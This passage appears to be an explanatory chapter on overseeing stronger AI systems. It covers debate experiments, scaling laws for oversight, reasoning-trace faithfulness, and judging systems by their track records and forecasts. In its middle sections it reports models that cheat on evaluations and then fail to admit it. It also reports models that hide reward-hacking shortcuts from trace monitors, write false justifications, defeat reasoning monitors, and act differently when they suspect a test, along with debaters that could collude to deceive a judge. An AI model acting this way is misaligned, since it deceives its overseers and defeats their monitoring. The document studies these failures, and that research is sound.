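Most recent experiments use a weaker AI model in place of the human judge. This allows many more debates, but a model may be misled by different errors than a person would. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak models to judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming and logic, as well as on questions about texts the judge could not see. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

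Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps a weaker judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could mark. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a copy of that model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree. The weaker judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, then decided whether the answer was correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

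The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising correct answers and another for recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly even if most answers were correct. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often the judge had done some of its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
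|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. Simpler instructions improved the judge's performance without a critic, which reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, debate lowered judges' acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before. This is useful if developers train a model on the verdicts.

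In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself after reading the critique. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often when it had a critique. In one of these cases, the critic correctly reported that a program failed when its input was 0, but the judge confidently dismissed the objection, wrongly claiming that the program had a special rule for 0.

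Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. The explanation is still plausible, because a judge can benefit from a critic only if the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks its objections.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the later replies, the judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. One independent critique was therefore about as useful as a full debate and required fewer replies. Adding a second consultant who argued for an answer did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit did not come merely from giving the judge more to read.

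Letting the proposer reply to a critique may matter more when the judge is weaker or when the models learn from the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment that used AI judges' verdicts as the training reward. The reply didn't help with the standard judge, but it improved the verdicts of a deliberately weakened one. The model trained with the weakened judge and the reply became almost as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and no reply.

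### Models that try to agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces competitive debate with a joint search for the truth. Two models start with different answers and identify the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. After each exchange, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge sees the discussion once the models agree or have had five turns.

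They tested this on expert-level multiple-choice questions where the models, or consultants, disagreed and one of them was right. The average results over two pairs of consultants and two weak AI judges were:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate, with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
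| More accurate consultant alone | 64.6% |

The gain over debate is large, but following the more accurate consultant without any discussion would have done slightly better. The judge also contributed very little. When the consultants agreed, it adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the method measures how often two models persuade each other of the right answer. Jiang and colleagues found that a stronger judge did better with ordinary debate, probably because it could learn from the conflicting arguments.

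The method assumes that both consultants are trying to find the truth. If one were dishonest, or both shared a mistaken belief, they could agree on a wrong answer and the judge would almost certainly accept it. Still, debate's low score shows that a weak judge may be unable to choose between two competent arguments, since choosing between the two original answers at random would have been right half the time.

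### How success changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to predict how well a weaker overseer would do against increasingly capable systems. They treat oversight as a game and give both players Elo ratings, the scores that chess organisations use to compare players. If the overseer has rating G and the system has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

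1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give a 50% chance. An overseer who is 400 points behind has a chance of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

A player's rating in a particular game may differ from its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure using a public ranking of AI models. They assume that below some level of general ability a model can't play the game properly, and that above some higher level it can't improve further. Between these levels, its rating in the game rises in a straight line as its general ability increases. As models become more capable, oversight becomes easier if the overseer's line is steeper than the system's, and harder if it is less steep.

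Researchers had AI models play four games: the party game Mafia, debate, hiding a malicious function in code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. In debates on one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models were better at writing malicious code that worked.

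Engels and colleagues also study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. If the system is 400 points more capable, the advantage disappears and direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, the overseer has a 200-point advantage at each step and succeeds 76% of the time. Both steps have to succeed, so the overall chance is 0.76², or 58%. Two intermediate models would lower it to 56%, because the extra step adds another chance to fail.

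For a system 400 points above the first overseer, the best nested arrangement would succeed an estimated 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. A judge who picked a side at random would win half of the debates, so the higher figure for debate is barely better than chance.

These percentages assume linear trends that may not hold beyond the models tested. All the players were AI models, and they behaved deceptively because the researchers told them to. The method is more useful than the numbers because it shows that a series of steps that each look reliable can still produce an unreliable result.

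### Correct verdicts and selective evidence

A debate can end with the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. In the debate over the flood wall, a model might truthfully show that the wall was worth building, but take all its examples of flood damage from one neighbourhood. The town would decide correctly about the wall but might wrongly conclude that other neighbourhoods were safe.

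*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) mathematically models the freedom a debater has when it reports a series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors in each. Suppose a true probability is 60% and the judge accepts anything from 59% to 61%. The debater can report 60.5% if some unrelated statement is true and 59.5% if it is false. The judge accepts either report, but over many rounds the pattern reveals more and more about that statement. The paper shows that the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without changing the verdict.

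As a partial remedy, they propose checking several rounds together for repeated small errors in the same direction. This takes the judge more work and limits only the kind of signal they studied. Their result shows that a test that scores only the verdict would miss a debater's influence on a person's beliefs through the choice and framing of true evidence. It doesn't show how strong that influence could be, because it concerns the information in a transcript.

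### Who checks the critic?

A critic seems to restart the regress that Mahran described, since somebody has to check the critic's objections too. Irving and colleagues designed debate to end the regress by continuing until the dispute reaches a point the judge can settle. In the tree example, the judge doesn't have to know whether the critic is reliable, because she can add up the subtree sizes herself.

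A judge who checks a critic's objections can catch its false alarms but not the errors it missed. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong. The critic objects to 240 of the wrong answers and, mistakenly, to 70 of the right ones. A judge who believes every objection rejects 70 right answers and accepts 60 wrong ones. If she checks each objection and always recognises the mistaken ones, she keeps the 70 right answers but still accepts the 60 wrong ones, because the critic didn't object to them.

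A second critic that independently caught 80% of errors would reduce those 60 to about 12. A copy of the first critic might miss all 60. Using a critic trained differently from the first could help, as could rewarding it for every real flaw it finds, though a reward won't help it find errors it is unable to recognise. Engels and colleagues also warn that capable debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. A critic could do this by agreeing with a wrong answer.

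Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone relies on a critic. The auditor uses a small set of questions with known answers to measure whether the critic identifies wrong answers better than the unaided judge does. She then reads some transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or only repeats them. A judge who only repeats them needs different instructions or more training, since further rounds of debate are unlikely to help. Because the audit needs questions that somebody can already answer, it can't measure how many errors the critic would miss on questions nobody can answer.

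## Reading the system's own explanation

Besides asking a critic to look for faults in an answer, a judge can ask the system that produced the answer to explain it. She might want evidence that the answer is right, or she might want to understand it. An explanation can serve one purpose without the other. A patient may have good evidence that a drug works without knowing how, and a student may understand a theory that is false.

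### What a trace leaves out

Most leading AI models write a reasoning trace before they answer. A language model produces text in small pieces, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result later, much as a person uses scrap paper. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408.

The model also does a lot of calculation before it writes each piece, and none of that appears in the trace. It might have arrived at 408 immediately and written the two products only because worked solutions usually include them. The trace would look the same either way. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

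A tester who can check every step of the multiplication doesn't need the trace to be faithful, because she can confirm that 408 is right however the model found it. She is treating the trace as an argument. If she can't follow the steps, she may still look in the trace for signs of how the model worked, such as a remark that it guessed. She is then treating the trace as testimony, which may be incomplete.

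In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured how often models' reasoning traces leave out something that influenced their answers. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), they gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

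At Claude's rate, a trace that mentions no hint is weak evidence that the model didn't use one. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, uses a hint for 400 of them, and mentions the hint in 100 of those 400. The other 900 traces mention no hint, but the model used one in 300 of them. A tester who reads one of these 900 traces should lower her estimate that the model used a hint only from 40% to 33%.

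In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers. A false justification is worse for a tester than an omission, because it may persuade her.

These models are now old, and the measure may have been too strict. In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued that a hint can influence the steps in a trace even if the trace never mentions it. For example, a hint that the answer is C might lead a model to examine C first and find a good reason for it. The trace would then include that reason but not the hint. According to Exame, for some models, more than half of the traces that had failed for not mentioning the hint were faithful by other measures.

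*Monitoring Monitorability* argues that, for most practical purposes, testers need to be able to identify particular things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm, but don't need proof of faithfulness. An investigator can discover a fraud from an employee's emails even if the emails don't record all of his motives. In the paper's experiments, monitoring the trace worked better than monitoring only the model's actions, and longer traces usually revealed more.

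This defence works best for misconduct that the model has put into words. If the model has not detected the mistake in Proof 4, its trace will look like the trace for a valid proof. A tester who cannot follow the argument also needs to find honest mistakes, and reading the trace for signs of cheating does little to help with those.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not reliable either. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI ran each of five leading models 475 times, and all five cheated in some runs, for instance by looking up answers online. When testers asked about it, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some had written almost no reasoning at the step where they cheated. Others had considered whether the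 action counted as cheating and then done it anyway. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

AISI used an automatic monitor to find the cheating and tested the monitor on examples that people had identified. The monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the counts as minimums.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can make a trace less informative. Developers often reward a model when its answers pass automatic tests, and the model may learn a shortcut, such as writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers can penalise shortcuts, but if the penalty depends on what the model writes in its trace, the model can avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut.

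Google found this effect in a small training run of its own that was not part of any production model. A penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google published the results in October 2026 with the release of Gemini 4 Argon, whose safeguards Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage from the safety report.

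During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose these signs are a good measure of the number of shortcuts, and that a batch of solutions contained 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end. A tester who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have found 888 at the start and about 801 at the end. She would have concluded that the number of shortcuts was falling, although it had risen by 26%. The number she missed would have risen from 112 to about 459.

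In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the decline, though comparing two runs cannot show how large the effect would be in other models.

Google tries to keep its models' reasoning traces useful by not training the models against the monitors that read them. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the company's appeal to other developers to preserve transparent reasoning too. Avoiding this training removes one cause of unreliable traces, but the review also notes that Argon can often defeat a monitor of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, though its performance on hard tasks drops somewhat.

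### Models that write less and suspect a test

A model may also become harder to monitor simply by becoming more capable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

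Models can now do more without writing anything down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the institute's figures. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. So a trace that contains no reasoning about a 40-minute problem is no longer good evidence that the model did not solve it.

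Recent models have also become better at leaving particular content out of a trace when testers tell them to, but doing this consistently over tens of thousands of words is still hard for them. The experiment doesn't show how often they leave content out without instructions.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

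These suspicions seem to be much less common in ordinary use. Exame reports an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes it examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A tester who reads traces only from tests may therefore be reading an unusual sample.

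A high rate of suspicion doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that a model's internal activity may indicate suspicion even when its trace doesn't. When Anthropic examined that activity, it linked suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the company says little about whether those choices made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

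Reading a trace can make a monitor less accurate. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra had to flag records in which GPT-6 Astra broke the rules. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. The explanations may have made the violations look reasonable, much as lay reviewers became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after reading its arguments. But OpenAI has not explained the result or said how many records the comparison used. The two models are also closely related and may overlook the same problems.

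This result conflicts with those in *Monitoring Monitorability*, so the value of a trace probably depends on the task and the reader. A tester can reduce the risk by judging the actions and writing down her verdict before she reads the explanation. If the trace then changes her mind, she can check which fact in it justified the change. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

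### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with school mathematics problems. They repeated three kinds of training:

1. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
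2. A stronger model, the helpful prover, learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
3. Another strong model, the sneaky prover, learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

The sneaky prover exposes weaknesses in the verifier. If the verifier accepts any solution that looks tidy, the sneaky prover will learn to write tidy wrong solutions. The verifier then trains on these and has to find a better way to judge solutions. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

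People who had little time to check solutions also became better at judging the helpful prover's work. The provers had trained only against a small AI model, and if their solutions had merely suited that model, people would probably have found them no easier to check.

The method reduces accuracy, because a model that must satisfy a weak verifier does less well than one trained only to get the right answer. Suppose a model can solve 90 out of 100 problems, but for 15 of those its only solution is too intricate for the verifier to follow. Those 15 solutions earn little or no reward, so training pushes the model towards simpler methods that may not work. The tester might have to choose between a model that produces 75 correct solutions she can check and one that produces 90 she can't.

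The sneaky prover also improved, and people became worse at judging its solutions. The same procedure teaches one model to make correct solutions clear and another to make wrong ones convincing. Training a model on approval from human raters can also make its wrong solutions more convincing. The tester benefits only if she knows which kind of model wrote the solution. The training also requires problems with known answers, since otherwise nobody could tell which solutions to reward. It may produce a clear style that carries over to harder problems, but that would need separate testing.

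This kind of training makes it easier to check whether a solution's argument is sound. It doesn't reward the model for reporting how it found the solution, so it doesn't make the trace a more reliable record of that process.

### Correct but not understood

A tester can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, but this won't help her factor any other number. Suppose the machine's output also includes the explanation that 8,051 is 90² − 7². She knows from school algebra that a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), so the factors are 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. She now understands the answer, though she is no more certain of it than before. She can also factor 9,991 herself, by noticing that it is 100² − 3², or 97 × 103.

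Many leading mathematicians believe that the purpose of their work is understanding. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the effort took 88 hours and used thousands of AI agents. Three days after the announcement, Tao published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

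The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. They argue that a solution used to be a sign of new ideas, because people needed new ideas to find one. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the work until, ideally, a textbook could present it to students. Solving the problem was "only a tool and proxy" for the understanding this process produced. If a machine can produce the solution and the rest of the process doesn't follow, counting solutions no longer measures progress in understanding.

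Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that standards of proof and understanding have changed before, as when mathematicians accepted computer-assisted proofs. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may take "a village of mathematicians", and Nguyen does not think that is necessarily a fault.

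Nguyen's examples show that a community can accept a proof that none of its members fully understands, although somebody usually understands each part. With a proof checker, people could certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if nobody understood some parts of it.

People can check a result without understanding it. The check is a real test, but only of the exact statement they checked. If they also understand the result, they can ask whether the statement captures the original problem, which assumptions the proof actually needs, and whether its method would work elsewhere.

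Mathematicians can get some of this understanding by rewriting a proof. A writer who explains a step to a student has to know why it is there, and she may discover that it is unnecessary or that the paper describes it wrongly. The medallists warn that ideas from AI will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and connect them to existing work. This work takes time, and machines can already produce proofs faster than experts can referee them.

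An AI system could write the simpler version too. If the original proof has passed a proof checker, a mistake in the explanation cannot make the theorem false, but it can still mislead the reader about why the theorem is true. She can guard against this by trying the explanation on a case it did not cover, as the tester did with 9,991.

Understanding a system's explanation does more to establish correctness when no proof checker is available. Suppose the model that recommended a flood wall explains that its estimate depends on an upstream dam continuing to hold back water. A resident who knows that the dam's owner plans to demolish it can see that the estimate is wrong, even if she could never have calculated the estimate herself. The explanation lets her apply information that the model lacked.

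### Learning from the system

An explanation may also make someone a better tester. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned to play far better than people by playing against itself. They developed a way to extract concepts and find positions that illustrated them, then tried to teach the concepts to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters became better at solving such positions.

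Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people do not yet have but can learn. This is encouraging for the most awkward capability gaps, where the tester lacks the concepts she needs. But four players are a very small sample, and practice alone may explain some of their improvement. They were also among the best players in the world, so an amateur might not have learned the same concepts. AlphaZero may also use concepts that the method could not extract.

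The algebra tester could improve in the same way. Once somebody explains why the minus signs in Proof 4 matter, she can tell Proof 4 from Proof 3 and mark similar proofs without help. Her judgement is still limited, but less than it was before.

She takes a risk if her teacher is the system she has to test. A system that had wrongly learned that the order of addition never matters could teach her that rule, and she would accept Proof 4 with more confidence. She could discover the mistake by adding the columns, because that check does not depend on the lesson. The grandmasters were in a better position, since a chess player can try a new idea in a game and see whether it wins.

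## Judging by outcomes and track record

A beginner who knows the rules of chess can see which of two programs wins a game, even if she can't judge a single move or understand why it worked. If she names one program before a ten-game match and it wins every game, she can be fairly sure it is the stronger one. If the two were equally strong and draws were impossible, the chance of that result would be about 1 in 1,000.

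She learns much less about any single move, since even Leela Chess Zero once recommended a move that it then rated as losing.

People can judge code by running it, and a chemist who doesn't understand why a model suggested a catalyst can make a batch and weigh the product. These tests work because the tester can recognize success without being able to judge the reasoning. But they cover only the cases she tries, so a faulty program can pass, as the tree-building program did on all its sample cases.

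### How a novice can choose between experts

Plato's patient had to choose a doctor without knowing medicine. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and lists five kinds of evidence that could help her decide whom to trust:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
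3. what other experts think of their competence, including their formal qualifications
4. signs that either of them has an interest or a bias
5. their track records

A novice usually can't assess an expert's premises, but she may notice that one of two experts rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman counts such rebuttals as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that polished speakers can seem better informed than they are. The warning applies even more to AI models, since nearly all of them write fluently.

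Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems when they don't judge independently. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who starts at even odds should be 80% sure of a claim after the expert endorses it. If a second, equally accurate expert independently agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, and the novice can be 94% sure. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first believes, the novice should stay at 80%, even if a thousand others do the same. Goldman shows that a follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to share the expert's belief when it is true than when it is false. Copies of one AI model are much like these followers. Models from different developers provide more independent evidence, but they have learned from much of the same text.

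Qualifications are also weaker evidence about models than about people. A medical degree is informative partly because people who can pass the exams usually have other abilities that a doctor needs. But two models with similar benchmark scores can differ widely in practical work.

As an example of bias, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company that publishes a model's test results may likewise have a financial interest in them. A novice can take that interest into account without knowing anything about the subject.

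### Claims that become plain later

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. But a novice judging a doctor seems to need medical knowledge to tell whether the doctor was right in the past.

He answers that a novice who can't check a claim now may be able to check it easily at another time. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone on the street in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it is. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, a novice can infer that the person has some special knowledge or method, even if she has no idea what it is.

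The same reasoning applies to repairs. A person who can't say what is wrong with an air-conditioning system can see that it works again after a mechanic has worked on it. Success is unlikely to be luck when there were many possible answers. Goldman mentions the first moon landing, for which engineers had to find a series of steps that would work among indefinitely many that would have failed.

Evidence from track records applies to machines almost unchanged, because the novice doesn't need to know how the predictor works. It is also the only one of the five kinds of evidence that doesn't weaken as the system surpasses every human expert by a wider margin. But she has to record each prediction before the outcome, precisely enough that the outcome could show it to be wrong, and count the failures as well as the successes.

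Goldman adds that once novices have verified some experts, those experts can vouch for others and train them. People should be more careful about assuming that a model's good record applies to its successor, because developers can change a model's behaviour with an update, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-4o too flattering.

### MYCIN and the specialists

Outcomes can be poor evidence when chance plays a large part in them. Researchers at Stanford University faced this problem in the 1970s with MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics. *The Problem of Evaluation*, an account of how they tested it, explains that they didn't just count recoveries because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others recover despite the wrong drug. If 80% of patients recover on the right drug and 70% on the wrong one, a single recovery is very weak evidence that the drug was right.

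The researchers therefore asked specialists to judge the advice. In two early studies, the specialists knew they were assessing a computer and seemed to apply different, perhaps stricter, standards. One specialist objected that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

Yu, Fagan and colleagues removed this source of bias in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five faculty members, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each recommended drugs for all ten, and the researchers added the treatment the patients had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

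| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Doctors who had treated the patients | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, so the result shows that it was about as good as the specialists at this task, not that it was better.

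The last column is an outcome measure, based on the germ that laboratories eventually identified. It is objective but incomplete, because a doctor can do well on it by prescribing several powerful drugs at once. The patients' own doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

The specialists often disagreed with one another. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, two of them chosen at random would agree 59% of the time on whether a prescription was acceptable. That is not much better than chance, because the specialists approved 53.5% of prescriptions overall, and two people approving that share at random would agree about half of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, no more than five of the eight specialists gave the same verdict.

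The specialists weren't always consistent with themselves either. In 15 of the 800 ratings, a specialist rejected a treatment he had recommended himself, and in 22, one rated identical treatments differently. Some of these inconsistencies probably arose because the specialists looked at the doses, which they had been told to ignore.

The researchers had hoped that a majority of experts would approve MYCIN's advice in at least 90% of cases. This target proved unrealistic, since the Stanford faculty could not reach it. The study also shows a limit of expert ratings, because the researchers counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even when both were wrong. A program better than all eight specialists would have lost marks whenever it disagreed with them.

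### Scoring forecasts

Scoring forecasts against events avoids this problem, because nobody has to be as good as the forecaster. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average of the squared errors. For forecasts p₁ to pₙ and outcomes o₁ to oₙ, each of them 1 or 0, it is

(1/n) × [(o₁ − p₁)² + … + (oₙ − pₙ)²].

Lower scores are better. Suppose a machine and a person forecast the same four events:

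| What happened | Machine's forecast | Squared error | Person's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event occurred | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| Event did not occur | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| Event occurred | 60% | 0.16 | 100% | 0 |
| Event did not occur | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.093** | | **0.203** |

The person was closer on three of the four events but has the worse score, because of one confident mistake.

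*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that the Brier score rewards forecasters for stating what they really believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and reports q instead, expects a score of

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

This is lowest when q is 0.7. Exaggerating to 100% would raise her expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, but that is also the best score anyone can expect on the toss of a fair coin. A score therefore means little until the tester compares it with another forecaster's score on the same questions.

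### What a clean record can show

A tester may care less about average accuracy than about how often a system fails badly. Suppose it fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, she sets this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

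For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. If the rate were 1%, she would see 300 clean trials in a row only 4.9% of the time. To lower the bound to one in a million, she would need 3 million clean trials.

MYCIN missed no treatable infection in ten cases. The exact formula is better than the approximation for so few trials, and it gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. The perfect record is therefore compatible with a failure in about one case in four.

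The bound also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If she catches only 60% of them, the bound after 300 clean trials rises from 1% to about 1.7% (1% ÷ 0.6).

Rare failures can matter more than everything the trials measure. Suppose a system saves a company £10,000 each time it works, but once in 10,000 uses it makes a mistake that costs £200 million. Such mistakes cost an average of £20,000 per use, twice the saving. Yet 97% of companies that tried the system 300 times would see no failure and conclude that it had saved them £3 million.

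### AI forecasters against people

Forecasting provides some of the clearest comparisons between AI systems and the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

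By July 2026, several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

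The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to use statistical adjustments to compare them with systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

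Good Judgment also points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that copies the market may score very well, but like Goldman's followers, it adds no information beyond what those prices already contain.

A superforecaster in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raised another worry, that with enough entries some system will pass the human mark by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, at least one would succeed 64% of the time.

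The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids some of these problems by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. For its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best AI systems into another. The AI systems could not see the professionals' forecasts. On a scale where 0 means equal performance, the AI team scored −1.25 over 99 questions, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the AI team often won by larger margins, as the machine did in the four-event example.

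*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team scored −0.26 in the summer tournament, a difference too small to show that either team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

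The best AI forecasters are therefore about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. Researchers could establish this without having to judge the quality of the systems' reasoning.

On some questions neither people nor machines predict well. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) scored eight AI systems and a prediction market on the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics, adding up the squared errors over all candidates. Someone who gave every candidate no chance would have scored 1. The best AI system scored 1.064 and the market 1.309, both worse, because they put their probability on people who didn't win. Only one system listed the winner, Francis Halzen, and it gave him a 1% chance.

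### Late, missing and unfamiliar outcomes

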